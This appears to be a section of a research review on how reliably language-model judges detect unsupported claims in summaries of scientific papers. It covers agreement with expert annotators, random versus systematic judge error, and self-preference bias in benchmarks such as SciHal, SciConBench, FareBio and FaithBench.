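A judge can sometimes work nearly as well with only part of the source. In a test on answers to questions, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text. It caught slightly fewer errors than it did with the whole source (90.8% instead of 92.7%) and raised slightly more false alarms (3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36). But these sources were short retrieved passages. The average arXiv paper in LongSciVerify has 249 sentences, so three sentences are only about 1% of it, and the search has far more chances to miss relevant sentences.

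Retrieving from the wrong document is worse than retrieving too little. When the judge received a source for a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 for the right source. This is a risk for summaries of several papers, where a search may return a passage about a similar trial.

Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for every error reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 and lowered the share of errors caught by only half a percentage point. The rule suits contradictions better than additions, because an addition has no source sentence to cite. Asking the judge to restate the source before giving a verdict did not help, and on HaluEval's news summaries it lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665.

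### Accuracy with longer inputs

Current large models can read a whole paper at once, but small judges may be less accurate on texts that long. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a test in which judges read a long text and chose the better of two responses. Kev-4B, a judge with 4 billion parameters, was right 78% of the time with 4,000 tokens of input. At 8,000 tokens, roughly the length of a 6,000-word paper, its accuracy was about 20 points lower. At 64,000 tokens it was 44%, based on only nine items. GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% throughout.

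Choosing between two responses is easier in one respect than checking a claim, because one of the two must be better. To call a claim unsupported, a judge has to rule out support anywhere in the paper. Roig found that how well models found facts in a document was only weakly related to how often they invented answers when the facts were absent. A judge that is good at locating passages may therefore still mark unsupported claims as supported.

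Factors besides length can make a source hard to use. Kumar and colleagues found that the source raised balanced accuracy on HaluEval's summaries only from 0.689 to 0.700, and they attribute this to the documents' length. But these are news articles, like those in FRANK, where the source raised the same judge's balanced accuracy by 0.2. The kind of error probably matters too, since a model was instructed to write HaluEval's false summaries and the judge could spot many of them without the source.

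*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that, like QAGS, compares answers to questions about the summary. The judge's tau with human ratings of consistency was 0.683 for news, 0.485 for arXiv papers and 0.030 for government reports, even though the papers and reports were about equally long. With another way of comparing answers, tau was higher for the reports (0.273) than for the papers (0.182).

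Such swings are unsurprising with so little data. The values for papers and reports are consistent with a ranking of 12 summarisation systems, which gives only 66 pairs to compare, so they appear to measure how well the judge ranks systems, not individual summaries. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges became less accurate with longer outputs on some datasets but not on others.

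On this evidence, the best judge for a summary of one paper is a large model given the full text, including tables and footnotes. Retrieval makes more sense for a small judge or a large set of papers, as long as someone checks a sample of the rejected claims against the full text.

### What the DocScope judges agreed on

In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report some of the highest published agreement between model judges and people on long documents. They had models answer 1,124 questions about 273 PDF documents, which averaged 51 pages. Each model also had to cite the pages and regions it used and state the facts it found there. A program compared the cited pages with the correct ones, and model judges assessed the regions, the facts and the answer.

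For factual consistency, Cohen's kappa between a judge and the majority of human raters ranged from 0.768 for GPT-5.4 to 0.880 for Qwen3.6-Plus. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were between 0.775 and 0.791. The raters agreed less with each other, with an alpha of 0.61. A judge can agree more closely with the majority than the raters do with each other because a majority vote cancels out some of the individual raters' mistakes.

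But these judges never read the long documents. People had already found the evidence and written it down as short facts, and the judge decided whether the model's sentences with citations stated each fact. The judge was instructed to count a sentence only if it cited the right page, which makes part of the decision mechanical.

The check also runs in the opposite direction from a hallucination check. The judge starts from a list of true facts and looks for them in the response, so it can detect omissions and wrong values. An invented extra statement matches no fact on the list and gets no label. The instructions also tell the judge to ignore unrelated errors in a sentence that states the right fact. A kappa of 0.88 is therefore good evidence that a judge can match two short texts, but not that it can check a summary against a 50-page document.

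The kappa for Qwen3.6-Plus also depended on how many facts the model judged at a time, falling from 0.880 to 0.827 when it labelled all the facts for a page in one prompt. Feng and colleagues used this cheaper method for their main results.

The models answering the questions had a task more like judging a summary against a whole paper, and they did less well. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 78.9% correctly. Accuracy fell when the evidence was on distant pages or in several parts of the document. Giving models only the relevant pages raised accuracy by 11.6 points for a large Qwen3-VL model but by 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Claude, the stronger model, had less trouble finding the evidence.

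A model can find the right part of a paper and still misread it. Feng and colleagues examined nearly 200 errors by hand. Of the errors where a model had found roughly the right region but stated a wrong fact, 76.5% came from misreading a table, a chart or other content. A judge checking the velorin trial's 18% could make the same mistake even with the correct table in its prompt.

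## How closely model judges agree with experts on scientific text

Researchers usually test a model judge by treating expert labels as the right answers, but experts often disagree on scientific text. If two doctors label three claims in ten differently, a judge cannot match both doctors on those claims, so its score depends partly on whose labels the researchers use.

### How far experts agree with each other

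*Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on 4,592 expert-labelled claims. The claims came from answers that Elsevier's research assistant, Scopus AI, wrote to 488 research questions, using up to 20 abstracts for each answer. To get enough errors of every kind, the organisers had a model alter 65% of the claims. A specialist in the field and one of Elsevier's models then each labelled every claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. If the two labels matched, the organisers kept that label. If not, which happened about half the time, a second specialist labelled the claim and a third made the final decision.

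The first two specialists agreed on 55% of the disputed claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297. When they used eight labels that separated different kinds of error, they agreed on 44% and kappa was 0.23. The disputed claims were harder than average, so agreement on the whole set would probably have been higher.

The two specialists' agreement also depended on the kind of error. At least one specialist labelled 54 claims as containing a wrong number, and both did so for 18 of them. At least one labelled 180 claims as omitting critical information, such as a condition on the result, but both did so for only four. For 82 of the 180, the other specialist labelled the claim as supported. Dropping "mild" from "mild asthma" is this kind of error, so experts seem to agree least about one of the main forms of overgeneralisation.

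A kappa from a small sample can be misleading. Fang, Dai and Karimi hired two doctors for FareBio, a collection of 175 plain-language summaries of biomedical articles (*Understanding Faithfulness and Reasoning of Large Language Models on Plain Biomedical Summaries*, 2024). In a training exercise, the doctors agreed on 94% of 34 sentences, but kappa was only 0.48. This would happen if one doctor flagged three sentences and the other flagged just one of those three. If the second doctor had then flagged one more of them, kappa would have been 0.78.

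Non-experts probably do worse, although none of these studies tested them. Elicit's contractors agreed on only 38% of unsupported claims, and the scores crowd workers gave news summaries for *SummEval* had almost no correlation with the experts'. Lack of knowledge is one likely reason. Anyone can check a number in a summary against the abstract, but deciding whether a result for "acute purulent rhinitis" also covers "acute rhinosinusitis" takes medical training. A reader who doesn't know that an asthma drug can relieve symptoms without improving lung function may not notice when a summary treats the two as one result.

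Experts can still have lapses of attention, and their work is slow. Each SciHal claim took seven minutes on average. The FareBio doctors needed about 110 hours for 1,445 sentences, at a cost of $5,500.

### One label for a whole summary

Many test collections give each summary a single label, and a summary is supposed to count as faithful only if every sentence is. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that raters instead accept a summary when most of it is right. Suppose the source supports the first two sentences of a three-sentence summary but not the third, so the sentences score 1, 1 and 0. The minimum score is 0, so the summary fails under the strict rule. The mean is 0.67, and a rater who goes by a general impression may let the summary pass.

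To test this, the researchers had five open-weight models judge every sentence in four collections, then compared the minimum and the mean of each summary's verdicts with the label for the whole summary. If a judge made no mistakes and the raters followed the strict rule, the minimum would match the label every time. A mean that correlates with the labels at least as well as the minimum therefore suggests that the raters were not strict. But the judge's own mistakes can produce the same pattern, because one false alarm turns the minimum to 0 and barely changes the mean. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes a judge could make before the test became invalid, and checked 492 sentences by hand to estimate each judge's error rate.

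The mean correlated better with the labels than the minimum did for all five judges on two collections and for three of the five on the others. With the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, the correlations on HaluEval were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. On DiverSumm, which includes summaries of chemistry and arXiv papers, they were 0.41 for the mean and 0.40 for the minimum.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. HaluEval has no human ratings of whole summaries, so it cannot show that such ratings are biased. Its "faithful" summaries are the ones published with the news articles, and some contain leftover web links that a judge would be right to reject. The other dataset with a clear result consists mostly of answers to questions, and the sentence-splitting software left so many fragments that the reviewer could not label 54% of the sample. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles,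 the test is valid only if a judge is wrong on fewer than 17.5% of sentences. According to the paper, the uncertainty intervals for all five judges lie below this limit, but in its table their upper ends are 22% to 26%.

A follow-up experiment on single sentences is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues split sentences from two human-labelled collections into atomic claims. All five judges rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences that people had passed in the first collection, and in 9.8% in the second. The researchers checked ten of these sentences from each collection and confirmed an error in four from the first and five from the second. At those rates, about one in twenty of the sentences that people had passed contains an unsupported detail. The sample is tiny, and the researchers knew that the judges had flagged the sentences.

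A non-expert could have found some of the confirmed errors, such as a wrong digit in a resolution's number. Another sentence presented certain concentrations as generally valid, though the source gave them only for two laboratory systems.

When human labels miss such errors, a judge that detects them agrees less with the labels. High agreement may then mean only that the judge misses the same errors as the raters. Asking experts about one claim at a time should reduce the problem, though the SciHal specialists still disagreed when asked this way.

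### How SciConBench scores a conclusion

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) describes SciConBench, a test built from Cochrane reviews, which assess and combine the available studies on a medical question. By October 2026 it had 9,214 questions. A model turned each review's objectives into a question, and the review's conclusions serve as the reference answer. An AI system has to search the web and write its own conclusion, and in the main test a filter blocks the review itself. The system synthesises evidence rather than summarising a given paper, but the scoring method could be used for either task.

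A six-step process splits each conclusion into atomic facts:

1. Software divides the text into sentences and removes those without content, such as "Happy to help".
2. GPT-5.1 splits each sentence into facts.
3. GPT-5.1 replaces vague references, such as "this method", with names.
4. GPT-5-mini looks for facts that lack a comparison or condition and adds it from the surrounding paragraph.
5. GPT-5-mini removes facts that are irrelevant to the question. (The process skips this step for the reviews' own conclusions.)
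6. GPT-5-mini removes duplicates among the facts from the same sentence.

The fourth step should restore conditions that splitting can strip from a result, such as the comparison with a placebo.

Two doctors checked 469 facts from 200 sentences and found 96.4% of the facts faithful to their sentences and 96.0% complete. In one failure, the original sentence attributed the finding of less chemotherapy toxicity with melatonin to "some studies", but the extracted fact presented it as a known association in some treatment settings. The model that splits sentences into facts can therefore also overgeneralise, and its errors count against the system that wrote the conclusion.

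A judge then compares the facts with the review. If a generated conclusion contains *n* facts, of which the review supports *s* and contradicts *c*, then

precision = (*s*/*n*) × (1 − *c*/*n*).

Suppose a generated conclusion contains ten facts, and the review supports six, contradicts one and neither supports nor contradicts the other three. Precision is the share of facts supported times the share not contradicted, 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. Recall is the share of facts in the review's conclusion that the generated one also states. If it states four of eight, recall is 0.5. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.54 × 0.5/(0.54 + 0.5), or 0.52.

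The penalty for a contradiction is mild. If the contradicted fact in this example were merely unsupported, precision would be 0.60 instead of 0.54, but a reversed treatment effect could do far more harm than an irrelevant addition. Jung and colleagues report that 45% to 84% of the generated conclusions, depending on the system, contradicted the review at least once. Many of these contradictions may be overgeneralisations rather than reversals, because the doctors' instructions define contradiction to include any fact that overstates the review or generalises beyond it.

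In the main comparison of eight systems on 268 recent reviews, OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the highest F1, 0.337. It reached 0.508 when it could also retrieve the review. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, later scored 0.411 without access to the review. These figures are not error rates for summaries, because the systems had to find the right studies first and a true fact lowers precision if the review doesn't mention it. When Jung and colleagues submitted the review authors' own conclusions as answers, F1 was 0.95, so even an ideal answer loses about 0.05 in scoring.

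### The SciConBench judge and two doctors

To test the judge, two doctors labelled 129 facts for precision and 119 for recall, spending about six minutes on each. A third doctor settled their disagreements. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge.

| Pair | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A and doctor B | 0.519 | 0.658 |
| Doctor A and the judge | 0.526 | 0.753 |
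| Doctor B and the judge | 0.497 | 0.637 |
| Average of the two doctors with the judge | 0.512 | 0.695 |

On average, the judge agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. Its agreement with them was slightly higher than theirs with each other on recall, but the difference means little because, with so few facts, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.06 or 0.07. Agreement was lower all round on precision, which has three possible labels and a whole review to check, compared with two labels and one paragraph for recall.

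When assessing precision, the doctors could read the full review, but the judge was given only its abstract and plain-language summary. Some of their disagreements may therefore come from details found only in the full review, in which case the test understates the judge's ability.

The test also makes the judge look better because Jung and colleagues chose its settings using the same facts on which they reported its performance. They tried three models with different prompts, temperatures and levels of reasoning, and reported the results for the best combination. The settings made a large difference. For precision, more reasoning lowered GPT-5.4-mini's macro F1 from 0.837 to 0.706. A fairer test would apply the chosen settings to new facts.

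The judge matched the final labels on 83.0% of the facts for precision and 90.3% for recall. The doctors' accuracy can be estimated from how often they agreed. For precision, the first two doctors gave the same label to 69.1% of the facts. If the third doctor always sided with one of them on the rest, they were each right on half of those facts on average, so their average accuracy was 84.6%. The same calculation gives 91.6% for recall. The judge was therefore nearly as accurate as a typical doctor, even though the comparison favours the doctors because their labels helped determine the final ones.

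An accuracy of 83% still means three or four wrong labels in a summary with 20 claims. Accuracy could differ on ordinary summaries, since fewer than half of the facts in this test were supported.

### Results from other scientific tests

The model judges of 2024 did much worse on FareBio. Seven systems wrote its summaries, and the doctors checked each sentence against the article's abstract and first section. They marked 11% of the sentences as unfaithful. The table shows how four models and two specialised checkers compared with the doctors. Fang and colleagues ran each model twice, once asking for a label alone and once for a label with supporting sentences from the article.

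| Judge | Kappa with doctors | Unfaithful sentences caught | All sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, label only | 0.35 | 38% | 9% |
| Claude 3, with evidence | 0.33 | 25% | 4% |
| GPT-4, label only | 0.29 | 40% | 12% |
| GPT-4, with evidence | 0.23 | 23% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5, label only | 0.19 | 17% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5, with evidence | 0.22 | 19% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B, label only | 0.04 | 9% | 6% |
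| Llama 3 8B, with evidence | 0.17 | 17% | 5% |
| AlignScore | 0.16 | 21% | 8% |
| SummaC, simpler version | 0.09 | 94% | 68% |

Claude 3 had the highest kappa, but its raw agreement with the doctors was 89%, the same as a judge would get by labeling every sentence faithful. SummaC caught nearly all the errors, but only because it flagged two thirds of all sentences.

The missed errors may often have been harmless. More than half of the unfaithful sentences contained true background information that was not in the article, such as an explanation of a technical term, and a judge could easily have marked these sentences as faithful.

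Kappa rose from 0.35 in FareBio to about 0.5 in SciConBench two years later. Newer judges may well be better, but the rise isn't good evidence of this because the two tests used different texts and labels. Unsupported claims were also much rarer in FareBio, which tends to lower kappa.

In the SciHal competition, the best system had a weighted F1 of 0.62 with three labels, and the leading teams scored 0.47 with eight. Weighted F1 averages the F1 for each label according to how common the label is. By the same measure, the first two specialists scored about 0.54 and 0.43 against each other. These scores don't show that the winning systems were better than a specialist, because the organisers scored them against final labels that a third specialist had helped to decide. However, Elsevier's model had disagreed with the first specialist on every test claim, which put any judge with similar weaknesses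 at a disadvantage.

The winning entry on three labels combined small models trained on SciHal's own examples. A team that prompted large models was close behind, at 0.58. A small checker trained on several thousand labelled claims from the same source can evidently compete with a large general model, as it can on news and other everyday text.

There is less evidence from computer science. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that write the related-work section of a paper, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as judges. Eleven doctoral students in computer science provided the human labels. The judges agreed with the students' majority view on 71.4% of comparisons of how well two sections were organised, 83.3% of decisions about which facts were vital, and 65.9% of decisions about which references were important. An appendix reports agreement above 70% for every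 task, which conflicts with the 65.9% figure.

The published tables imply a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of about 0.63 for facts and 0.32 for references. Some samples look very small. Every percentage in the organisation table is a multiple of one seventh, and every percentage in the facts table is a multiple of one twelfth, so the results could be based on as few as seven comparisons and twelve facts.

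The students' main tasks concerned organisation and importance. A separate judge checks whether the cited sources support a claim, which is closer to detecting hallucination. Patel and colleagues warn that this judge underrates sections written by people because it is given only the title and abstract of each paper those sections cite. They therefore replaced its scores for those sections with estimates from a small manual check.

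### Whether the judge's reasons are right

A judge can give the right label for the wrong reason. Suppose a summary correctly says that 84 adults took velorin but wrongly adds that their lung function improved. If the judge rejects the summary because of the number of adults, its label counts as correct, but anyone who follows its explanation will change the correct number and leave the error in place.

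Fang and colleagues tested whether models could find the article sentences that doctors had highlighted as support for summary sentences they judged faithful. GPT-4 found 76% of the highlighted sentences, Claude 3 70%, Gemini 1.5 69% and Llama 3 56%. GPT-4 found 85% when summaries stayed close to the article's wording and 72% when they reworded it more.

Only 43% of the sentences that GPT-4 cited were ones the doctors had highlighted, but the rest were not necessarily wrong, because the doctors did not have to highlight every relevant sentence and overlapped only modestly with each other (F1 of 0.51). Fang and colleagues examined a sample of the mismatches and found that some of the cited sentences were good evidence, which a doctor had overlooked. Others were irrelevant, and in some cases the model had copied the summary sentence and presented it as evidence from the article. The study used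 only faithful sentences, so it did not test whether a judge can explain what is wrong with an unfaithful one.

Asking for evidence also made the two strongest judges miss more errors. GPT-4 caught 40% of the unfaithful sentences when it gave only a label and 23% when it also had to quote support. Chiang and Lee found the opposite for ChatGPT on news, where asking for an explanation improved the scores. Perhaps a model that has to quote supporting sentences finds something similar in the article and accepts it as support. Asking a model to explain its verdict, whichever way it goes, doesn't push it to look for support.

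Jung and colleagues required their judge to quote the source and justify each label, then looked for patterns in its mistakes. One pattern was that the judge treated medical terms with nearly the same meaning as different. For example, one generated conclusion was that antibiotics do not meaningfully shorten longer-term symptoms in children with acute upper respiratory infections or acute rhinosinusitis. Both doctors labelled this as supported, citing a sentence in the review about antibiotics for the common cold. The judge quoted the same sentence but rejected the claim because the review discussed colds and purulent rhinitis, not rhinosinusitis, and "persistent" symptoms instead of "longer-term" ones.

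The judge had therefore found the right evidence but interpreted it more literally than the doctors did. Its interpretation was defensible, because the instructions required a supported fact to match the source's scope without further inference, and the doctors' interpretation relied on some inference. If the judge is consistently this literal, however, it will give lower scores to systems that paraphrase freely.

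Other mistakes came from claims with more than one reasonable interpretation. One claim was that extra rehabilitation on top of the usual programme "may" help people after a stroke. According to the text, higher doses of therapy generally gave better results in the later phases of recovery. One doctor accepted this as support because the claim was hedged. The other doctor and the judge did not, because the text never mentioned adding therapy to a usual programme. The judge's answer counted as an error only because the final label followed the first doctor.

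*FactPICO* (2024) is another expert-labelled collection of plain-language summaries of medical evidence. Its experts rated how each summary handled the main elements of a clinical trial, including the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. As Fang and colleagues note, the experts also wrote reasons for their labels, so researchers can compare a judge's reasons with theirs. To save time, the experts did not mark where each element appeared in the summary, so researchers can't use the collection to check directly whether a judge has identified the right words. The study also compared measures of overall factuality with ratings of single elements. A measure could do badly in that comparison partly because it assesses something broader than the experts rated.

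The SciHal specialists wrote one to three sentences justifying each label, but the competition scored only the labels. DeepScholar-Bench provides even less to check because it instructs its claim judge to answer 1 or 0 without any explanation.

### What "as good as a second expert" means

Jung and colleagues conclude that their judge performs about as well as the experts. It also passed the Alternative Annotator Test, a statistical check on whether a model can stand in for one of several human raters. This means replacing one doctor with the judge should change the labels about as much as replacing that doctor with another.

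A model judge that matches a second doctor is useful for comparing systems over thousands of facts, but less reassuring for a single claim. The two doctors disagreed on 31% of the facts when rating precision, so the judge is no more dependable than one doctor working alone. Jung and colleagues brought in a third doctor for the disputed facts.

Moderate agreement between experts also limits what the comparison can detect. Suppose two experts each label 100 claims as supported or unsupported, and each is right about 80, with their mistakes falling independently. They will agree on about 68 claims. A judge that was right about all 100 would agree with each expert on only 80, and anyone who took one expert's labels as the truth would count 20 errors the judge had not made.

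Shared blind spots have the opposite effect. Suppose that 10 of the 100 claims leave out an important condition, and that both experts and the judge overlook it every time. They agree on all ten but are wrong. If their other mistakes are independent and they again agree on 68 claims in total, each of them gets 31 of the 100 claims wrong, up from 20 before.

Model judges could plausibly have such blind spots on scientific text. A sentence that is missing a condition still reads well and resembles the source, and even the SciHal specialists rarely agreed when an omission mattered. The SciConBench judge could not detect a limit stated only in the body of a review, and the doctors, who spent six minutes per fact, may also have relied heavily on the abstract.

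SciHal's organisers accepted a label whenever the first specialist and the model agreed, so any mistake they shared would go uncorrected. The published counts suggest that this may have happened. Only 35% of the claims were left unaltered, but 38.7% were labelled "supported". Even if every unaltered claim received that label, about 170 altered ones must have received it too. Some of these alterations may not have introduced a real error, while the specialists and the model may have missed the errors in others.

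Researchers can tell these cases apart by planting errors. If a researcher deletes "mild" from a correct sentence about velorin, the error is known without relying on anyone's judgement. The researcher can then count how often the experts miss such errors, how often the judge does, and how often both do. Planted errors may not be typical, but this would directly measure how often the judge and experts miss the same errors, which their agreement rate cannot show.

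## Systematic and random errors in model judges

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same summary. Suppose a velorin summary omits the word "mild", and a judge checks it five times. If the judge flags the omission on three runs and passes the summary on the other two, the variation is random error. If it passes the summary every time because it treats a missing condition as harmless, the error is systematic.

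Averaging repeated runs reduces only random error. If a judge's scores for one summary have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of 16 runs has a standard deviation of 0.8/√16, or 0.2. But if the judge also scores any summary written in a certain style half a point too high, averaging more runs will not remove that error. With yes-or-no labels, voting can lower accuracy. Taking the majority of three runs raises accuracy from 70% to 78% on a claim the judge usually labels correctly, but lowers it from 30% to 22% on a claim it usually gets wrong.

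### How often judges repeat their own verdicts

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured random error by running three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompt and settings. The judges were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and a version of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In one test, each judge labelled 5,212 summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their sources. The summaries came from the SummaC benchmark, six sets of summaries that Laban and colleagues assembled to test their method of the same name. In the table, alpha measures how well a judge's three runs agreed, and the other columns give balanced accuracy against the human labels.

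| Judge | Alpha between runs | Single run (average) | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

If a judge flags half of all summaries, an alpha of 0.33 means that two runs give the same label about 66% of the time, and an alpha of 0.79 means about 89%. Balanced accuracy still hardly varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points for Llama and 0.3 for Qwen3. Random errors mostly cancel over thousands of summaries, so a judge can get nearly the same benchmark result in each run even if its labels for individual summaries often change.

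Overall, Qwen3 clearly outperformed the two older versions of SummaC, the distilled DeepSeek model roughly matched them, and Llama did worse. The trained version of SummaC still had the best result on one of the six sets, and its developers had used that set's training examples.

Majority voting across runs added one to three points. Turning off sampling makes a judge give the same label every time, but it does not make that label more likely to be right. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning it off hurts performance, but the drop relative to a single sampled run is no larger than the usual variation between runs. The only real disadvantage is probably losing the gain from voting.

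Most of Qwen3's mistakes appear to be systematic. If its two labels were about equally common and its error rate was about 21%, two runs would disagree on roughly 11 summaries in 100, and each run would be wrong on about half of those. Both runs would then be wrong on about 15 summaries in 100. Some of these could be errors in the human labels, but more runs would not correct either kind of error.

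Adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed the judges' consistency. The instructions may have caused some of the variation, because they listed "key points missing from the summary" among the inconsistencies. A faithful summary can leave out a key point, and which points are key is a matter of opinion. The benchmark has only one human label per summary, so it is not known whether people would have been more consistent.

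### Self-preference and the idea of self-recognition

The best-known systematic error is self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested for it in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Each model summarised 1,000 news articles from the CNN and Daily Mail collection and 1,000 from XSum. It then judged its own summaries in pairs against those by another model or a person, without being told who wrote them. All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over the human ones.

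That last result is weak evidence of bias. Most of the BBC's summaries in XSum contain information that isn't in their articles, so a judge that preferred a model's summary could often be right.

A comparison between two models avoids this problem. If GPT-4's average preference for its own summaries over GPT-3.5's is 0.7, and GPT-3.5 scores the same summaries the same way, GPT-3.5's preference for its own should be 0.3, so that the two figures add up to 1. For every pair of models, the sum was more than 1, so at least one judge in each pair had overrated its own summaries.

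But a judge can overrate its own work by guessing. Suppose GPT-4 correctly prefers its own summaries to Llama 2's with a probability of 0.8, while Llama 2 guesses and so prefers its own with a probability of 0.5. The two probabilities add up to 1.3, even though neither judge favours itself. Llama 2 may have come close to guessing, since it reversed its choice in 89% of cases when Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 and 25% for GPT-4.

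A model may prefer its own writing because it recognises it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognition, the more it preferred its own summaries. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference.

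In another experiment, Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its source, sometimes falsely. On XSum, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own. The labels made no clear difference on the other dataset or for Llama 2. These results fit the proposed mechanism, but the researchers say the correlation doesn't prove it.

### Telling bias from quality and from guessing

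A strong model may prefer its own text because it is biased or because that text is better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge's win rate for its own text can't show which explanation is right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing the judge's score for its own response with a "gold" judgment from another source and counting only the difference as bias. This is a clear improvement, but when the gold judgments come from other models, the method misses any bias they share with the judge.

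Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, also correct for guessing. They take questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and record how often the judge prefers its own answer anyway. They then replace that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model and repeat the comparison. If *s*(own) is the judge's average probability of choosing its own inferior answer and *s*(other) is the probability for the replacement, then

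self-preference = *s*(own) − *s*(other).

The table shows how much this changes the picture for judges from the Qwen2.5 family on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests.

| Parameters | *s*(own) | Self-preference after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
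| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest models chose inferior answers about half the time, the rate expected from random guessing, whether the answers were their own or another model's. Before correction, their errors on their own answers make them look the most biased. The largest model made far fewer such errors, but more than half of them were specific to its own answers. Self-preference may therefore be a bigger concern with capable judges than it appears from the raw figures.

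Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, including the one on news summaries. On average, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the self-preference those studies would have reported, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. But the correction could also remove real bias. If a replacement answer comes from a closely related model, a judge biased towards the whole family's style will favour both answers, and the subtraction will cancel out that bias.

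Other recent studies also find that models' preference for their own summaries is smaller or less uniform than the early work implied. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared each model's score for its own summaries with the average score from other judges, using summaries in several subject areas and languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than the other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own lower.

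Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text to remove clues from writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Judges scored a selection higher when told it was their own and lower when told it was someone else's, whether or not the label was true. Anyone using a model judge should therefore remove names and other signs of authorship from the summaries.

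### Leaving out a judge's verdict on its own text

With several judges, researchers can discard each model's scores for its own summaries and average the rest, as Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues did in their comparison of human and machine summaries. This removes a model's bias toward its own summaries, but not a bias that all the judges share. If five judges each add 0.3 points to text in a typical chatbot style, every model's summary still gains 0.3 points over a human one.

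Models are likely to share preferences when their developers train them on much the same web text, or on answers from each other's models. *Beyond the Surface* identifies data from the later stages of training as one factor in self-preference. In the comparison by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, the judges still favoured the human summaries, so any shared preference for machine-written text was too weak to reverse the result.

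Leaving out each judge's verdicts on its own summaries can also introduce a small error. Suppose one of five judges scores every summary one point lower than the others do. Its scores lower every other model's average by a quarter of a point but don't affect its own average. Using each judge's ranking instead of its raw scores avoids this.

The judge's favouritism may matter less when the question is narrow. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, had three models count the responses that contained hallucinations from a range of systems. O3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick both counted the fewest for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini, the third judge, ranked itself second, counting 31 among its own responses and 29 among o3-mini's.

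### FaithBench and the errors on which detectors disagree

Judges from different developers can still fail on the same summaries. Bao and colleagues chose the summaries in FaithBench to expose such cases. They ran five detectors (three trained checkers, plus GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges) on summaries from ten models. They kept source passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed noisy passages, 75 passages and 750 summaries remained.

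The detectors did little better than guessing when checked against the experts' labels. In the table, a summary counts as hallucinated if the experts found an unwanted or questionable claim in it.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (trained checker) | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o, whole summary | 56.2% |
| o3-mini, whole summary | 58.9% |
| o1-mini, whole summary | 61.2% |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o, claim by claim | 62.3% |

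These figures partly follow from how the cases were chosen. When five detectors split three to two, either three or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on that summary is 60% or 40%, however good they are on other summaries. A four-to-one split gives 80% or 20%. A collection made up mostly of such splits pulls the detectors' average accuracy towards 50%. Bao and colleagues therefore warn that their results may not hold for ordinary summaries.

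The selection also makes some comparisons unfair, because GPT-4o helped choose the cases and o1-mini and o3-mini did not. Part of those two models' lead over GPT-4o may therefore come from the selection, as may part of the six-point advantage of checking claim by claim with RAGAS. In later tests by Tamber and colleagues, which left out benign and questionable cases, GPT-4o scored 65.3% claim by claim and 65.9% on whole summaries with its better prompt.

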